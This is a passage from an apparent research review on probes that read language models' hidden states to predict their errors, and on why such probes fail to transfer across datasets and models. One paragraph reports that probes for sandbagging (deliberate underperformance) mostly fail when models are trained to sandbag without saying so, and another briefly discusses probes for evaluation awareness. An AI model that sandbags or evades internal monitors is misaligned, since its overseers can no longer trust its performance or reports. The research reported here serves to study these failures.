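This signal was also present in the text. A separate language model trained to predict correctness from the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, whose only advantage may be that it takes less compute to run. Once the original model had answered a question several times, the early probe added no measurable information beyond the agreement between those answers.

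Other studies had similar results. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or another model's for the same question. On standard tests, the model's own hidden states were no better than the other model's. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did, and 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

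*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Linear models that estimated economic statistics from hidden states were often more accurate than the figures that the language models wrote, particularly for less common statistics. This held for language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The linear models had an advantage because they were usually trained on a few dozen correct figures. But the researchers could also improve on the written answers without any correct figures for the statistic in question, which is stronger evidence that a model's activations can hold useful information about a quantity even when the model writes a poor estimate.

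### The token after the answer

The strongest case for a separate internal error signal comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026). The researchers asked Gemma 3 27B, one of Google's open models, 7,227 trivia questions. The model gave a short answer to each, along with its confidence in that answer. They then showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was correct. Finally, they asked it for the correct answer.

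They trained probes on the hidden states at several tokens during the checking stage. One of these tokens was the line break straight after the answer. It comes before the instruction to check, so its hidden state can depend on the question and the answer but not on that instruction. Even so, a probe on this hidden state at layer 30 of 62 predicted the model's verdict almost perfectly.

| What the probe predicts | Output signals (AUROC) | Probe (AUROC) |
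|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will call its answer correct | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| The same, for wrong answers only | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether the model will change a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed answer will be right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The output signals in the first two rows include token probabilities and stated confidence. The first row also uses whether the answer was correct, and the last two rows use how strongly the model leaned towards its verdict. The hidden state therefore contains information about the verdict that is missing from the stated confidence.

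The researchers tested whether the model uses this information by scrambling the answer's tokens. This almost destroyed the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the line break's original hidden state recovered about 74% of that ability. Replacing the line break's hidden state with an average one had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

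But the first two rows of the table are about what the model will say, not what is true. The probe's score had a correlation of 0.91 with the strength of the verdict and only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. The verdict itself raises few false alarms but misses most errors. Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly, then accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. In 1,000 questions, it would make about 245 errors and catch 78 of them, with about 15 false alarms. A probe that copied the verdict exactly would miss the same 167 errors. It would remove the need to ask the model for its verdict, but asking would give the same information.

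The output signals fail only in the last row. When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and neither its confidence nor its verdict showed which changes would succeed. The probe did somewhat better than chance. On the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored 0.679, compared with 0.575 for the output signals. So hidden states seem to contain some information, absent from the output, about whether the model can fix an error, but not enough to rely on.

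### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A monitor that could find the step where the reasoning went wrong would be more useful than one that only rejects the final answer, because the model could retry from that step.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (October 2026), using hard maths problems and Qwen3 models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. They cut off each failed attempt at various steps and had the model continue from there, usually 8 or 16 times, to see how often it still reached the right answer. If at most about one continuation in ten succeeded from some step onwards, they treated the attempt as lost from that step. For example, an attempt may start with a good approach and then be lost when the model gets a sign wrong.

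This gave them three types of failure. They also trained a probe to predict whether the final answer was right, and counted an error as missed if the probe gave the answer at least a 50% chance of being right. These are the results for the larger model:

| Type of failure | Share of failed attempts | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Lost from the start | 53% | 80% |
| Lost at a particular step | 38% | 81% |
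| Still recoverable at the end | 9% | 47% |

Overall, the probe missed more than three-quarters of the errors, partly because it flagged an attempt only when it estimated a less than 50% chance of success. Only about 17% of all attempts failed, so an attempt had to look very bad to fall below that threshold. A higher threshold would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

The probe's AUROC was 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only 11 features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked and how long its sentences were, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe had to beat the text classifier by 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states, and this one did not. However, adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, similar to the gains Li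 and his co-authors found on multiple choice.

Probes were less successful at finding the step where an attempt failed. The researchers trained a second type of probe for this on the smaller model, and it came within two steps of the right place 46.3% of the time. A rule that ignored the content and always guessed the same fraction of the way through the attempt came that close 46.9% of the time. The rule was more accurate than the probe in all ten training runs. On the larger model, a different probe scored 42.9% and the rule scored 50.3%.

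These tests don't prove that the information is missing. Because of a technical fault, the probes often read a hidden state from earlier in the text than intended, sometimes from the previous step. The labels were also noisy because they depended on a few random continuations. When the researchers averaged five of the pointing probes, the result beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one version of the experiment, though not clearly in the other, so the probes had evidently picked up something besides length. A separate approach traces the circuits behind each reasoning step to find invalid steps rather than the point of no return.

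### Which errors can a probe see?

A language model's hidden states sometimes contain the right answer when its output is wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) describes a test with competing variables, in which a model sometimes wrote the wrong one of about 50 possible values. In those cases, a probe on the last layer identified the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. A probe can, at least in principle, detect this kind of error because the activations and the answer disagree.

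Other errors involve no such conflict. Suppose a model's training text often mentions a poet alongside Paris, so the model answers that she was born there. She was actually born in Lyon, but nothing the model learned indicates this. It retrieves "Paris" in the same way that it would retrieve a true fact.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that when a model made something up without drawing on any learned association, its hidden states formed distinctive clusters, and detectors worked well. When a false answer rested on a learned association, the hidden states largely overlapped with those of true answers, and standard detectors failed. They conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true.

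This limit exists because a model's hidden states depend only on its weights and the text in its context, while the correctness of an answer also depends on the world. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal* describes correctness as a relation "that the model need not represent". If nothing in the weights or the text conflicts with a false answer, a probe has no conflict to detect. The probe may still flag the answer because the model often gets similar questions wrong, but then it is relying on the error labels it was trained on, and a classifier that reads only the question might do just as well.

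The two kinds of error aren't sharply distinct, because some errors that look confident in the output leave signs of uncertainty in the hidden states. When asked again, Gemma changed 27% of the wrong answers it had called correct. The probe at the line break predicted these changes with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.556 for the output signals.

For the other 73%, Gemma called the wrong answer correct and then kept it. These make up about half of all its errors, and they are the ones Gemma is most likely to have been confident about throughout. Catching confident mistakes takes information from outside the model, such as a reliable reference work. A second language model may help less than expected if, as Ashuach and colleagues suspect, models tend to get the same questions wrong.

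## Why does a code that works on some inputs fail on others?

Error probes often do much worse on questions from outside their training collection, sometimes no better than guessing. One possible reason is that the probe was a spurious code from the start, following a cue such as the length of the answer. Another is that the language model carries information about its errors in a different form for each kind of question. Either would cause poor transfer, so researchers need further tests to tell them apart.

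### A probe that measures length

Suppose a language model has two units that could help predict errors. The first unit's activation rises with the length of the answer. The second unit's activation rises less dependably, when something else in the model conflicts with the answer. The training set has six answers, and all the wrong ones happen to be long.

| Training answer | Length unit | Conflict unit | Truth |
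|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | right |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | wrong |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | wrong |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | wrong |

The length unit orders all nine wrong–right pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 1.0. The conflict unit orders seven correctly and ties on two, so its AUROC is 0.89. A training procedure that selects the best predictor will therefore select length. We now test both units on four new answers, two right and two wrong, with one long and one short answer in each group.

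| New answer | Length unit | Conflict unit | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 0 | right |
| 8 | 5 | 1 | right |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | wrong |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | wrong |

The length unit's AUROC falls to 0.5, while the conflict unit still scores 0.88. A real probe would probably use both units. With a weight of 1 on length and 0.3 on conflict, it would still score perfectly on the training set but only 0.75 on the new answers.

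The result can also be worse than chance. If the wrong answers in another collection are mostly short guesses, the length unit ranks nearly every pair backwards and its AUROC approaches 0. A score far below 0.5 therefore means that the probe still separates right answers from wrong ones in the new data, but in reverse order.

More training answers of the same kind wouldn't help. If wrong answers in this collection are always long, a code that relies on length will fit 6,000 of them as well as it fits six.

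### How much do probes lose on new questions?

In *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026) measured the loss on Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google. They used nine collections of medical questions, including government health pages, patient forums and licensing exams, and five collections of reading questions, with answers in a passage given to the model. Their probes read the hidden state just before the first word of the answer, so they had to predict errors before the model made them.

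The researchers trained a probe on one collection and tested it on another of the same type, for every possible pair. These are the AUROCs:

| Questions | Same collection | Another collection | Range over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (72 pairs) | 0.624 | 0.558 | 0.378–0.808 |
| Reading (20 pairs) | 0.759 | 0.709 | 0.526–0.834 |

The average drop in performance is modest, but the medical probes could not drop far, because they were not much better than chance even on the collections they were trained on. The range matters more than the average to someone choosing one probe for one new collection. A few of the medical collections had only eight to ten errors in their test sets, so the extreme figures are rough.

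The probes did not transfer at all between the two types of question. Probes trained on all nine medical collections averaged 0.500 on the reading questions, and probes trained on all five reading collections averaged 0.489 on the medical ones. The two types differed in topic, in whether the question came with a passage, and in how an error was defined. A second language model graded the medical answers, while a reading answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with the reference answer. Some of the failure may therefore come from the labels rather than the activations.

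Transfer can also work in one direction only. Kumaran and colleagues repeated their experiment on the line break after the answer with a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. A probe trained on that task to predict whether Gemma would accept its own answer scored 0.934 on trivia, not far below a probe trained on trivia. The trivia probe scored only 0.587 on the sentence task, compared with 0.868 for the probe trained on that task. If the researchers had tested only the trivia probe on the sentence task, they might have concluded that the two tasks had nothing in common.

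Whether a code works on new inputs also depends on the language model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* describes correctness probes for three models. Each probe was trained on one of three collections of short factual questions and tested unchanged on the other two. Its margin was how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the more common label. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 18.9 percentage points on questions from the same collection and 15.2 points on the others, so 81% of it remained. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average margin on the other collections was negative.

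Model size doesn't seem to be the reason. On one of the collections, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the best text-only classifier by 24.9 points, while the probe for the larger Qwen3-4B beat it by 5.8. The study suggests that Llama's probe did better because Llama's developers trained the model to decline questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, a step that the technical reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't mention. This is only a guess, because the models differ in many other ways.

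### Checks that can expose a spurious code

Researchers have several ways to check whether a probe relies on an accidental cue, and the length probe passes some of them.

In a **shuffled labels** test, researchers randomly reassign the labels "right" and "wrong" many times and check how often the probe scores as well as it did with the real labels. There are 20 ways to mark three of the six training answers as wrong, and only one of them gives the length unit an AUROC of 1.0, so its success is unlikely to be luck. But the test doesn't rule out a spurious code, because length is correlated with errors in that training set.

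Shuffling the labels is still useful for checking small effects. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal*, a probe could beat the text-only classifiers by about one point even with shuffled labels, partly because the probe's score was the best from 29 layers, while the text-only score was the best from only four classifiers.

A **control task** tests whether a probe is so flexible that it could learn almost anything. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the idea in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are meaningless, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe gets 90% on the real task and 88% on the control task, we learn little about the network from its success. The length probe passes this check too, since a single weight can't memorise much.

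A **text-only baseline** is a classifier that is given the text, or simple facts about it, but no activations. Here a word count would also score 1.0 on the training set. The probe may therefore be using length, and its training score is not evidence that it uses anything else. This check is limited because a baseline can reveal only the cues it can detect.

A **matched dataset** separates the cue from the target. The four new answers did this by including long and short answers of both kinds. This is the most direct of these checks, but the designer has to suspect the cue before building the dataset.

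| Check | Result for the length probe | Does it expose the cue? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Far better than with most random labels | No |
| Control task | Cannot memorise arbitrary labels | No |
| Text-only baseline | Word count does equally well | Yes, if someone tries word count |
| Matched dataset | AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 | Yes |

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a perfect score can mislead. They took 250 problems for each of three kinds of reasoning: deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40 in Qwen3-14B, a linear probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the problems of each kind came from a different benchmark, so the probe might only have recognised the benchmark.

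To test this, the researchers subtracted the part of each activation that they could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the length of the response. A new probe trained on what remained was right about 33.5% of the time, which is chance level for three categories.

That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the deductive problems, and no others, came from one benchmark, so subtracting everything linked to that benchmark also subtracts everything a linear probe could use to recognise deduction. Sahoo and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have removed real signal, and they leave subtracting only the number of options and the length to future work. They also tried pushing the activations towards a different kind of reasoning. This did not work significantly better than pushing them in random directions, but they tested it on at most 15 problems. The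 100% accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model has three modes of reasoning, though it may still have them.

Better-matched designs have also raised doubts about probes some researchers have used to argue that language models can tell when they are being tested. Test questions tend to have a standard layout that ordinary requests lack. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* describes a two-by-two set of prompts that partly separates layout from purpose, and reports that the probes mostly responded to layout.

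*The Illusion of Intent* studies probes that detect malicious requests. When the researchers removed the most telling words, the probes' AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10. If those words had been the only information available, the score should have dropped to about 0.5, which is chance level. A score below 0.10 means that the probes usually ranked harmless requests as more suspicious than malicious ones, so some remaining cue must have pointed the wrong way.

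The cue can also be text that openly states what the probe is supposed to detect. In *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a probe for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) had an AUROC of 0.89 when the text could reveal the behaviour, for example in the instructions or the model's written reasoning. On models trained to sandbag without mentioning it, the AUROC was 0.51. For biased answers, the figures were 0.74 and 0.58. This is discouraging for internal monitors, because someone who reads the text can already catch the openly stated cases.

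Weaker probes also pick up cues. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports on probes that rate language learners' proficiency. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the correct ratings and 1 is perfect, the probes averaged 0.587 on familiar collections and 0.379 on others. Their lead over a baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. According to the paper, this happened because the probes had partly learned which languages and topics went with high ratings.

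Some probes detect more than keywords. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests written so that their wording pointed to the wrong answer, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B were right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used only the text. The model's hidden states therefore held information that those classifiers didn't get from the wording.

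### When the signal points elsewhere

A probe can pass checks for simple cues and still fail to transfer. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on questions from TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite misconceptions. They gave the language model a right and a wrong answer to each question, and the probe learned to tell the two apart. On new questions from the same collection, the probes' AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.97 across 11 models.

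Because the answers were paired, neither the topic nor the difficulty of a question could reveal which answer was right. Answer length alone scored only 0.54, while the probe scored 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. Yet the probes transferred badly to three other collections, on school science, common sense and fact checking. Their average AUROC across the three ranged from 0.39 to 0.66, depending on the model. Even for Llama 3.2 3B, which did so well in the confabulation study, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.65.

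New probes trained on each of the three collections reached between 0.61 and 0.96. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that the information was present but lay in a different direction. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that a direction fitted to science questions helped much less on TruthfulQA than one fitted to TruthfulQA itself.

The most extreme case was HaluEval, a collection of true and made-up answers. The TruthfulQA probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47 there, while probes trained on HaluEval scored about 0.98 or higher. In one comparison, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles. But unrelated directions should give a score near 0.5, so the score of 0.18 probably arose because something that went with right answers in TruthfulQA went with wrong ones in HaluEval.

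There is also reason to doubt that the HaluEval probes were detecting correctness. One of them used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, and scored 0.977, while its counterpart on school science scored only 0.579. The HaluEval probe was probably detecting something in the wording of the made-up answers, since GPT-2 seems unlikely to have learned so much more about HaluEval's questions than about school science. If a probe succeeds after retraining, the collection contains a usable difference between right and wrong answers, but that difference may be a spurious code too.

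### Three explanations, tested together

Bhandari, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, list three possible reasons why error probes fail to transfer:

1. The labels go together with accidental cues, such as the length or phrasing of the answer.
2. The probes are too simple, because a single direction misses part of the signal.
3. Language models have no general signal of whether their answers are right.

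To test the first explanation, the researchers changed what the probe had to predict. After a model answered a trivia question, they added the word "True" or "False", and the probe had to predict whether the added word was appropriate.

| Model's answer | Added word | What the probe should predict |
|---|---|---|
| Right | True | appropriate |
| Right | False | inappropriate |
| Wrong | True | inappropriate |
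| Wrong | False | appropriate |

The four cases were equally common in the training data, so neither the answer's length nor the added word can predict the label alone. Even if wrong answers are usually long, half of the long answers come with an appropriate word and half with an inappropriate one.

The researchers trained probes of this kind and ordinary right-or-wrong probes on one collection, TriviaQA, for three models with about 2 to 3 billion parameters. They then tested them on that collection and on two new ones. Both kinds of probe were small neural networks with three hidden layers. Their AUROCs were:

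| Model | Test questions | Ordinary labels | Four balanced cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | TriviaQA | 0.769 | 0.759 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.654 | 0.745 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.541 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | TriviaQA | 0.752 | 0.687 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.694 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | TriviaQA | 0.615 | 0.732 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.607 | 0.678 |
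| Qwen 2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.585 | 0.573 |

For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better on the familiar collection, TriviaQA, and worse on both new ones, as one would expect if the probes relied on cues specific to TriviaQA. Overall, the balanced cases gave better results in five of the six tests on new collections.

However, the two methods differ in the token they read as well as in their labels. The ordinary probes read the last token of the answer, while the others read the added word, so the position may account for some of the gain. Balancing also doesn't fully protect this type of probe from cues. A neural network with hidden layers can learn the rule "inappropriate if the answer is long and the word is True, or if the answer is short and the word is False". That rule uses only length and the added word, yet it works whenever wrong answers are long. Bhandari and colleagues mention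 this possibility.

A comparison with linear probes tested the second explanation. The networks scored 0.05 to 0.10 higher than the best linear probe on TriviaQA and did better in five of the six tests on new collections. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the simplest linear probe scored 0.672 and the network scored 0.573. PopQA asks about obscure people and things, and the models often asked for clarification, which was graded as a wrong answer.

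As for the third explanation, all six scores on new collections were better than chance in a test with 1,000 random shuffles of the labels. The researchers conclude that the models do have a general signal of correctness. The test rules out luck, but not a cue that all three collections share. All three also ask short factual questions, so the result is little evidence of how well the signal would work outside trivia, for example on medical advice.

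### Training on several sources

Balancing the labels works only for cues that someone has thought of, or that depend on the answer alone. Training on several collections may work even when no one has identified the cue. Suppose we add a second set of answers, in which the wrong ones are short, to the six in the length example. Across both sets, the length unit no longer predicts errors, so training has to rely on the conflict unit.

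Cho and colleagues tried this by training on three collections and testing on a fourth. The last two columns show average AUROCs on the three collections other than TruthfulQA.

| Model | TruthfulQA, tested at home | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
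| Mistral 7B | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Three GPT-2 models | 0.73–0.75 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 |

Some of these gains may be smaller than they look. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper implies that Qwen2 1.5B averages about 0.65 when trained only on TruthfulQA, not 0.53. The improvement is still large for all five newer models. The GPT-2 models hardly benefited. They are smaller than the others and were not trained to follow instructions, so the experiment can't show which difference is responsible.

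All these probes read answers that the researchers supplied. Jafar and colleagues provide evidence on whether the same gains would appear when a model writes its own answers. They trained on every collection of one type except the one they tested on.

| Questions | One other collection | All other collections | The tested collection itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.558 | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| Reading | 0.709 | 0.763 | 0.759 |

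When trained on several sources, the probes did about as well as probes trained on labelled examples from the tested collection. The researchers also looked for questions that appeared in more than one collection, since this overlap could have made transfer look easier than it is. They found 29 near-duplicates between two of the medical collections, but excluding related collections together made little difference.

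Using several sources can make up for a lack of labels, but it can't make a weak signal strong. On the medical questions, a classifier that only counted words scored 0.582, and the difference from the probe's 0.627 could have been chance. On the reading questions, the word-count classifier scored 0.547, far below the probe's 0.763. This comparison supports the reading probe but casts doubt on the medical one, although both recovered about as much as they could from having more sources.

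### Carrying a monitor to another model

Developers often replace their language models, and a probe trained on the old model doesn't normally work on the new one. Each of the probe's weights applies to a particular entry in a vector, and the hundredth entry in one model doesn't correspond to the hundredth entry in another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The two models have the same number of layers and vectors of the same length, but the probes did no better than chance.

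Their solution is to describe each input by how similar it is to a fixed set of other inputs, called anchors:

1. Choose a few hundred inputs as anchors and run them through both models.
2. For each anchor and each new input, join the activations of all layers into one long vector.
3. Measure the angle between the new input's vector and every anchor's vector.
4. Train a probe on these angles in the first model.
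5. Compute the same angles in the second model and apply the probe unchanged.

The angle between two vectors u and v is

angle(u, v) = arccos[(u · v) / (|u| |v|)]

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. Here is a tiny example with two anchors:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor A | (1, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Anchor B | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 3) |
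| New input | (1, 2) | (0, 1, 2) |
| Angle to A | 63° | 63° |
| Angle to B | 27° | 27° |

The two models' vectors have different numbers of entries, but the angles match. A probe that flags inputs closer to B than to A would work in both models. Anchors also suit codes that people can't read, because nobody needs to know what the entries or the angles stand for. However, they require the two models to arrange inputs in a similar way, which isn't guaranteed.

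Bakker and Louizos tested the method on three tasks: predicting which option in a multiple-choice question is correct, detecting unsafe responses, and predicting from the first 128 tokens of a maths solution whether its answer would be right. They chose as the source the model whose probe transferred best to the other available models, without using any labels from the target model. The table gives AUROCs.

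| Task | Ordinary probe, same model | Anchored probe, same model | Anchored probe from another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two options | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| General knowledge (MMLU), two options | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Science (SciQ), two options | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Unsafe responses (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe responses (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
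| Maths (MATH-500) | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

The maths result is the most relevant to catching errors, because there the probe predicts whether the model will succeed. A probe from another model did as well as an ordinary probe trained on the model itself. The multiple-choice results are less impressive than they look, because if a model usually picks the correct option, a probe that only detects the model's choice will also score well, yet be wrong exactly when the model is. Probes for the model's choice transferred even better, with AUROCs of 0.98 or more.

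On TruthfulQA with two options, probes from every other model scored close to chance on Llama 3.2 3B, the model that answered those questions least accurately, although a probe trained on Llama itself worked well. Transfer was generally worse for models with low accuracy. On maths, the transferred probe scored 0.524 on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.785. GPT-OSS-20B therefore contained the information, but not in the arrangement the other models shared. This may be because it sends each token through only some of its parts, but its training also differs from that of the other models.

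Scores for detecting unsafe responses from new model families ranged from 0.575 to 0.876. The lowest scores are uncertain because only 1.0% to 4.8% of the newer models' responses in those tests were unsafe.

A probe trained on a small model can work very well on a large one. A general-knowledge probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.948 on one with 70 billion, compared with 0.960 for a probe trained on the larger model itself. Transfer from the larger model to the smaller one was near chance. Developers could therefore collect labels on a small, cheap model, but they would still need some labels from the new model to check whether the probe worked there.

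Anchors sometimes helped with new questions as well. An anchored probe trained on competition maths scored 0.753 on school maths problems within the same model, compared with 0.630 for an ordinary probe. The anchored probe still scored 0.705 when the model changed too. But an anchored probe trained on BeaverTails, a curated set of prompts, scored only 0.651 on the real conversations in Toxic-chat with a new model. The real conversations were further from the anchors, so the angles probably described them less well.

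### Which remedies worked, and why

Several remedies helped for simpler reasons than their design suggests. Jafar and colleagues improved their probes by keeping only 250 of the 2,560 activations. When they chose activations that seemed to predict errors consistently across the sources, the medical AUROC rose from 0.627 to 0.689. On the reading questions, choosing the best predictors in the pooled data raised the AUROC from 0.763 to 0.807. But 250 activations picked at random gave 0.677 and 0.788, so most of the improvement came from having fewer weights to fit rather than from choosing the right activations.

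Of the supposedly consistent activations chosen for the medical questions, only 10.7% had the same direction of relationship with errors in all eight training collections. The others rose with errors in some collections and fell with errors in others. A stricter rule that took direction into account still did no better than random choice on the medical questions.

The researchers found the same pattern in a training method that penalises a probe for doing better on some sources than on others. The method scored 0.669 on the medical questions, better than the basic probe, but it scored 0.691 with the penalty switched off and everything else unchanged. The improvement came from the gentler training procedure, which stopped before the probe could fit every detail of its training data.

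Restricting what the probe can learn helps most when there are few training examples. Jafar and colleagues had roughly 1,300 to 2,600 examples for 2,560 activations, so the probe could easily learn accidental patterns. Cho and colleagues also had small training sets, and on Qwen2 7B, keeping only the five directions most closely related to correctness raised transfer to three collections by 0.10 to 0.14. Bhandari and colleagues had about 643,000 examples for Gemma, and a similar restriction made the probe worse. When they kept only the 32 directions along which the activations varied most, the probe lost little on TriviaQA but fell from 0.653 to 0.540 on PopQA, so a test on familiar questions alone would have missed most of the loss.

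Methods that adjust a probe to new data gave mixed results. One uses about 100 unlabelled questions from the new collection to make the training activations vary like the new ones. It raised one medical probe's score from 0.657 to 0.691, but most of the gain came from a single patient forum, and on the reading questions it lowered the score from 0.807 to 0.793. Giving the basic medical probe 50 labelled examples from the new collection brought its score to only 0.641, lower than the random choice of activations scored without any such examples.

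The more successful remedies made accidental cues less useful during training. With several sources, a cue that works in one can fail in another. Balancing the labels breaks the link between a cue and the target, and a probe with fewer weights is less able to fit coincidences. The penalty and the consistency rule gave the probe no new evidence about which patterns were accidental. Matching the activations' variation helps only if the collections differ in that variation and not in what an error looks like. Neither choosing fewer activations nor matching their variation fixed transfer between medical and reading questions, where scores stayed between 0.415 and 0.485.

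Training a probe on several sources helps when a code has no label, because nobody has to guess the accidental cue. But the sources have to differ in that cue. If wrong answers are long in every source, the probe will still learn to detect length.

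## Does changing an internal code improve the decision?

People can use a probe that transfers well to detect errors on new questions, but doing so doesn't correct them. Researchers have tried to improve the answers by changing codes in a running network or by using codes in training.

### Information a network holds and information it uses

A network holds information if someone can recover it from the activations, and uses that information if changing it would change the decision. In the lamp network, anyone can read the picture's average brightness from unit C. But the final step adds C to both the "left" and "right" scores, so C never affects which is higher.

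Someone who only watched the network might not notice this. If most pictures with the lamp on the left came from a bright room, C would usually be high when the decision was "left", and a probe on C would predict the decision well. The lamp network is small enough to check by reading its weights, but a large network has far too many paths from one unit to the output, so the practical test is a causal intervention, which means changing C alone and seeing whether the decision changes.

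The simplest interventions work along a direction. Let z be the activation vector and v a direction of length 1. The product z · v, used earlier to compute angles, measures how far z extends along v. This formula removes that part of z:

z′ = z − α(z · v)v

Setting α = 1 removes the component of z along v, and setting α = 2 reverses its direction without changing its size. The formula z′ = z + αv instead adds αv regardless of what z contained before.

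Here are the results for the input (4, 1), whose activation vector is (3, 0, 2.5). The "left minus right" direction is (1, −1, 0) divided by √2, so its length is 1.

| Intervention | New vector | Scores (left, right) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 0, 2.5 | 8.5, 2.5 | left |
| Remove brightness (unit C) | 3, 0, 0 | 6, 0 | left |
| Remove "left minus right" | 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 5.5, 5.5 | tie |
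| Reverse "left minus right" (α = 2) | 0, 3, 2.5 | 2.5, 8.5 | right |

Interventions can mislead too. An intervention may have no effect only because the network holds the same information elsewhere, as Gemma apparently did in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. A large change can also disrupt a network so much that its answers change regardless of what the direction represents. Researchers therefore often compare the result with the effects of equally large changes in random directions.

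### Tracing the computation behind a reasoning step

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, went from detecting errors to correcting them. They studied Llama 3.1 8B on logical expressions, arithmetic with brackets and school maths problems. Their method examines one step of the model's written reasoning at a time:

1. **Replace the hard-to-read parts.** Each layer of the model contains a block called a multilayer perceptron. The researchers trained a substitute for each block, called a transcoder, which produces nearly the same output using 131,072 features, at most 128 of them active at once.
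2. **Trace the influences.** At the last token of a reasoning step, they start from the most probable next tokens and work backwards to find which features and input tokens influenced them, and how strongly. The result is a graph, with points for the tokens and features and weighted arrows for the influences.
3. **Prune the graph.** They keep the parts that account for about 80% of the total influence.
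4. **Describe its structure.** They turn each graph into a fixed list of numbers.
5. **Classify.** They train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the step is right.

Some of the numbers describe the whole graph, such as how many features remain and how probable the top next token is. Others give the average, maximum and spread of the features' activations, their influence, and how many are active in each layer. The rest describe the graph's shape: how densely the points are connected, whether a few features act as hubs, and the length of the shortest path from input to output.

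None of these numbers indicates what a feature means. Researchers use transcoders in the hope of getting readable features, but the classifier uses those features as unlabelled codes.

These are its AUROCs for detecting wrong steps, along with those of the best output signal and the best probe on the hidden states:

| Problems | Share of steps that are wrong | Output signal | Probe | Graph classifier |
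|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| School maths | 6.6% | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The graph classifier does best on all three, but the probes were suspiciously weak. On logic and school maths, they worked best on layer 0, which contains only the tokens' initial vectors, before the model has computed anything. A better probe might narrow the gap.

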